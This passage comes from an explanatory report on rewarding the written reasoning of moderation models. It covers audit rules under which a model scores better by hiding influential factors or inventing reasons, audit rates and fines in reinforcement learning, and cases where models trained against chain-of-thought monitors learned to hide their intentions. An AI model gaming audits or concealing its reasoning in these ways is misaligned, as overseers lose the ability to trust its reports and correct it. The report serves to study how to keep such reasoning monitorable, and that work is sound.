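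The ANCHOR method adds a correct trace to each group because a model learns nothing from a group in which every sampled trace fails. If five sampled traces receive a reward of 0 and the added one receives 1, their advantages are about −0.45 and +2.24. Qwen3-1.7B gained the most and solved 99.3% of the puzzles after this training. The other two models reached only 60.6% and 65.7%.

ANCHOR requires a full correct trace for every training question, which a program can write for these puzzles. It would also do little about B2. If four rollouts all reach "keep" through that mistake, each receives a reward of 1. Adding trace A leaves every advantage at zero because it also receives 1.

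### Auditing only the reasons a model gives

Checking every reason takes a lot of work, so a team may check only some of them. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the way the team chooses which reasons to check affects what the model has an incentive to report. In the paper's setting, a model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input, or *factor*, influenced the answer. The true influence Δ is the probability that the answer changes when an auditor replaces that factor. The auditor estimates Δ from *n* replacements.

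The model loses the squared difference between its report *p* and the auditor's estimate. On average, an audited factor costs

$$(p - \Delta)^2 + \frac{\Delta(1-\Delta)}{n}$$

The second term comes from the auditor's sampling error, and it lowers the model's score even when the report is honest. If the chance of an audit is fixed in advance, the model can't avoid this penalty, and honest reporting gives the best expected score. But if the auditor concentrates on the factors that the model reports as important, the model can avoid the penalty by reporting that nothing mattered.

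Suppose a model keeps the bus post. The attribution to another man has an influence of 0.5, the condemning sentence 0.8 and the word "today" 0. The auditor checks one factor with three replacements. If the chance of checking a factor is proportional to its reported influence, an honest report has an expected score of −0.065, which is lower than the score of 0 for a report of all zeros.

Rewarding the model for each audited reason creates the opposite problem. The verdict of the model behind trace C doesn't depend on any part of the post. If the model correctly reports zeros, it gets no audits and no bonus. With a bonus of 0.25, reporting an influence of 0.3 for the condemning sentence earns 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, so the bonus rewards the model for inventing a reason.

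The proposed remedy is a mixed rule that reserves part of the audit budget for checks that ignore the report:

$$\sigma_j = \alpha w_j + (1-\alpha)\,k\,\frac{p_j}{\sum_l p_l}$$

$\sigma_j$ is the chance of auditing factor *j*, *k* is the number of audits, α is the reserved share (the "floor"), and $w_j$ sets how the reserved audits are divided. With an equal division, the example gives the following expected scores.

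| Reported influence (attribution, condemnation, "today") | No floor | 10% floor | 20% floor | All audits independent of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.5, 0.8, 0 | −0.065 | −0.063 | −0.061 | −0.046 |
| Silent: 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.034 | −0.068 | −0.342 |
| Slightly inflated: 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 | −0.061 | −0.060 | −0.059 | −0.049 |

A 10% floor is not enough here, because honesty beats silence only when the floor is above about 18%. Even with a 20% floor, the model does slightly better by claiming that "today" had an influence of 0.1, because this draws audits away from the factors with more sampling error. The theorem for the mixed rule only guarantees that honesty beats complete silence above some threshold. In this example, honesty beats both alternatives in the table only when the floor is above about 54%. Even then, a smaller exaggeration about "today" would do slightly better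 than honesty, unless all the audits are chosen independently of the report.

The problem was milder in the researchers' simulations, which used influences measured on four question sets. A program that chose the report with the highest reward hid 36.9% of the factors when audits followed the report. With a 10% floor, about 98% of its reports on factors were truthful.

Zhang and colleagues asked five commercial models to choose among possible reports, but did not train any models. When the models could see the payoff for each report, they overwhelmingly chose silence under the first rule and honesty when audits were independent of the report. They adapted much less when they saw only a description of the rule. Reinforcement learning might still teach a model to hide reasons, since it reinforces whatever earns a high reward, even if the model doesn't understand the rule. The short explanations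 in Meta's study are a warning, because a trace with fewer claims also gives a grader less to criticise.

### How often to audit

A team with a fixed budget must also decide how often to check and how heavily to penalise what it finds. Wang and colleagues tested this during reinforcement learning. Most responses received the ordinary reward, but a random share received the gold score instead, minus a fine if the ordinary reward had been far too generous. The researchers kept the audit rate multiplied by the size of the fine constant:

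| Share of responses audited | Fine per unit of excess reward | Win rate against the model before training |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large fines, even though the expected fine was the same. For a response with half a unit of excess reward, it was 0.5 at either audit rate. Under a classic economic model of crime, the two policies should deter equally well. Across audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20%, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5).

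Rare audits cut the capture index from 0.41 to 0.20, but the win rate hardly changed. The audits had made the gold score part of the reward, and the index depends on that score, so a team that relied on the index would have overestimated the benefit.

More frequent audits also give the model more information from the gold score, which could explain part of the result. At a 5% audit rate without fines, the win rate was 68.0%, only 1.4 points higher than with no audits. The researchers conclude that the fines caused most of the improvement, but they ran this control only at the 5% rate.

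They also suggest that rare, large fines make training erratic because a few responses dominate each update. This explanation may not apply to GRPO, which divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight otherwise equal responses receives a fine, its advantage is about −2.65 whether the fine is 2.5 or 25. The size of a fine might therefore matter little under GRPO, which would be another reason to audit often.

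Wang and colleagues also tried targeted audits, which checked a response when two reward models disagreed by more than a set amount. Each targeted audit was about as effective as a random one. A small excess of responses fell just below the threshold, as if the model were learning to avoid the check, but the difference from random audits could be due to chance. These results are a reason for moderation teams to have experts read a random sample of traces throughout training, though nobody has tested this on reasoning steps.

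### Should developers reward written reasoning at all?

Developers use a trace to explain a verdict to a user or moderator and to find out what the model is doing. Training the trace may improve it for the first purpose but damage it for the second.

Results like those of Nie and colleagues support rewarding reasoning. Their models wrote fewer unsupported sentences and gave better answers. The grounding reward tested with GRACE also improved both, at least as scored by its model judges. Rewarding only verdicts can leave mistakes like B2 in place.

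The opposing argument is that a model can learn to write reasoning that a grader scores highly without changing how it reaches its verdicts. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which a model trained against a monitor that read its reasoning learned to hide its intentions. OpenAI aims not to grade its models' chains of thought, its term for these traces, during reinforcement learning, but it did so by accident for several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. Its analysis found no clear loss of *monitorability*, meaning how well a reader can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. But OpenAI couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough training of this kind would do damage.

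Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the analysis it reviews. Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, one technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected three models, including Claude Mythos. These accidents are weak evidence of what happens when developers deliberately reward a moderation model's reasoning throughout training.

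Meta's prompts included an account's follower count, which the bus policy does not mention. Suppose a model sometimes relies on that number and includes it in the trace. A grader that checks the reasoning against the rules would penalise that step. Training might then stop the model from using the number, or only from mentioning it. A moderation team could find out which by changing only the follower count and measuring how often the verdict changes. The figures in this table are invented.

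| Model | Verdict changes with the follower count | Trace mentions the count |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 15% |
| After training that removes the influence | 2% | 1% |
| After training that hides the influence | 19% | 1% |

A grader that reads only the traces would score the last two models alike. The test should therefore compare models that start out identical and receive the same reward for verdicts but different amounts of reward for reasoning. People who don't know which model wrote a trace should label its grounding. The team should also edit steps such as A3 to see whether the verdict still depends on them. OpenAI has published datasets and code for its monitorability tests, which could be a starting point, but a moderation team would need cases based on its own policy.

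If grounding improves and hidden influences weaken, the team has good reason to reward the reasoning. If the influences remain but the traces stop mentioning them, the team could leave the traces ungraded, have the model write a separate explanation for the user, and grade only that explanation. The training update would have to skip the trace, much as *SingGuard*'s training skips the opening verdict. Otherwise, the reward for the explanation would also shape the reasoning before it.
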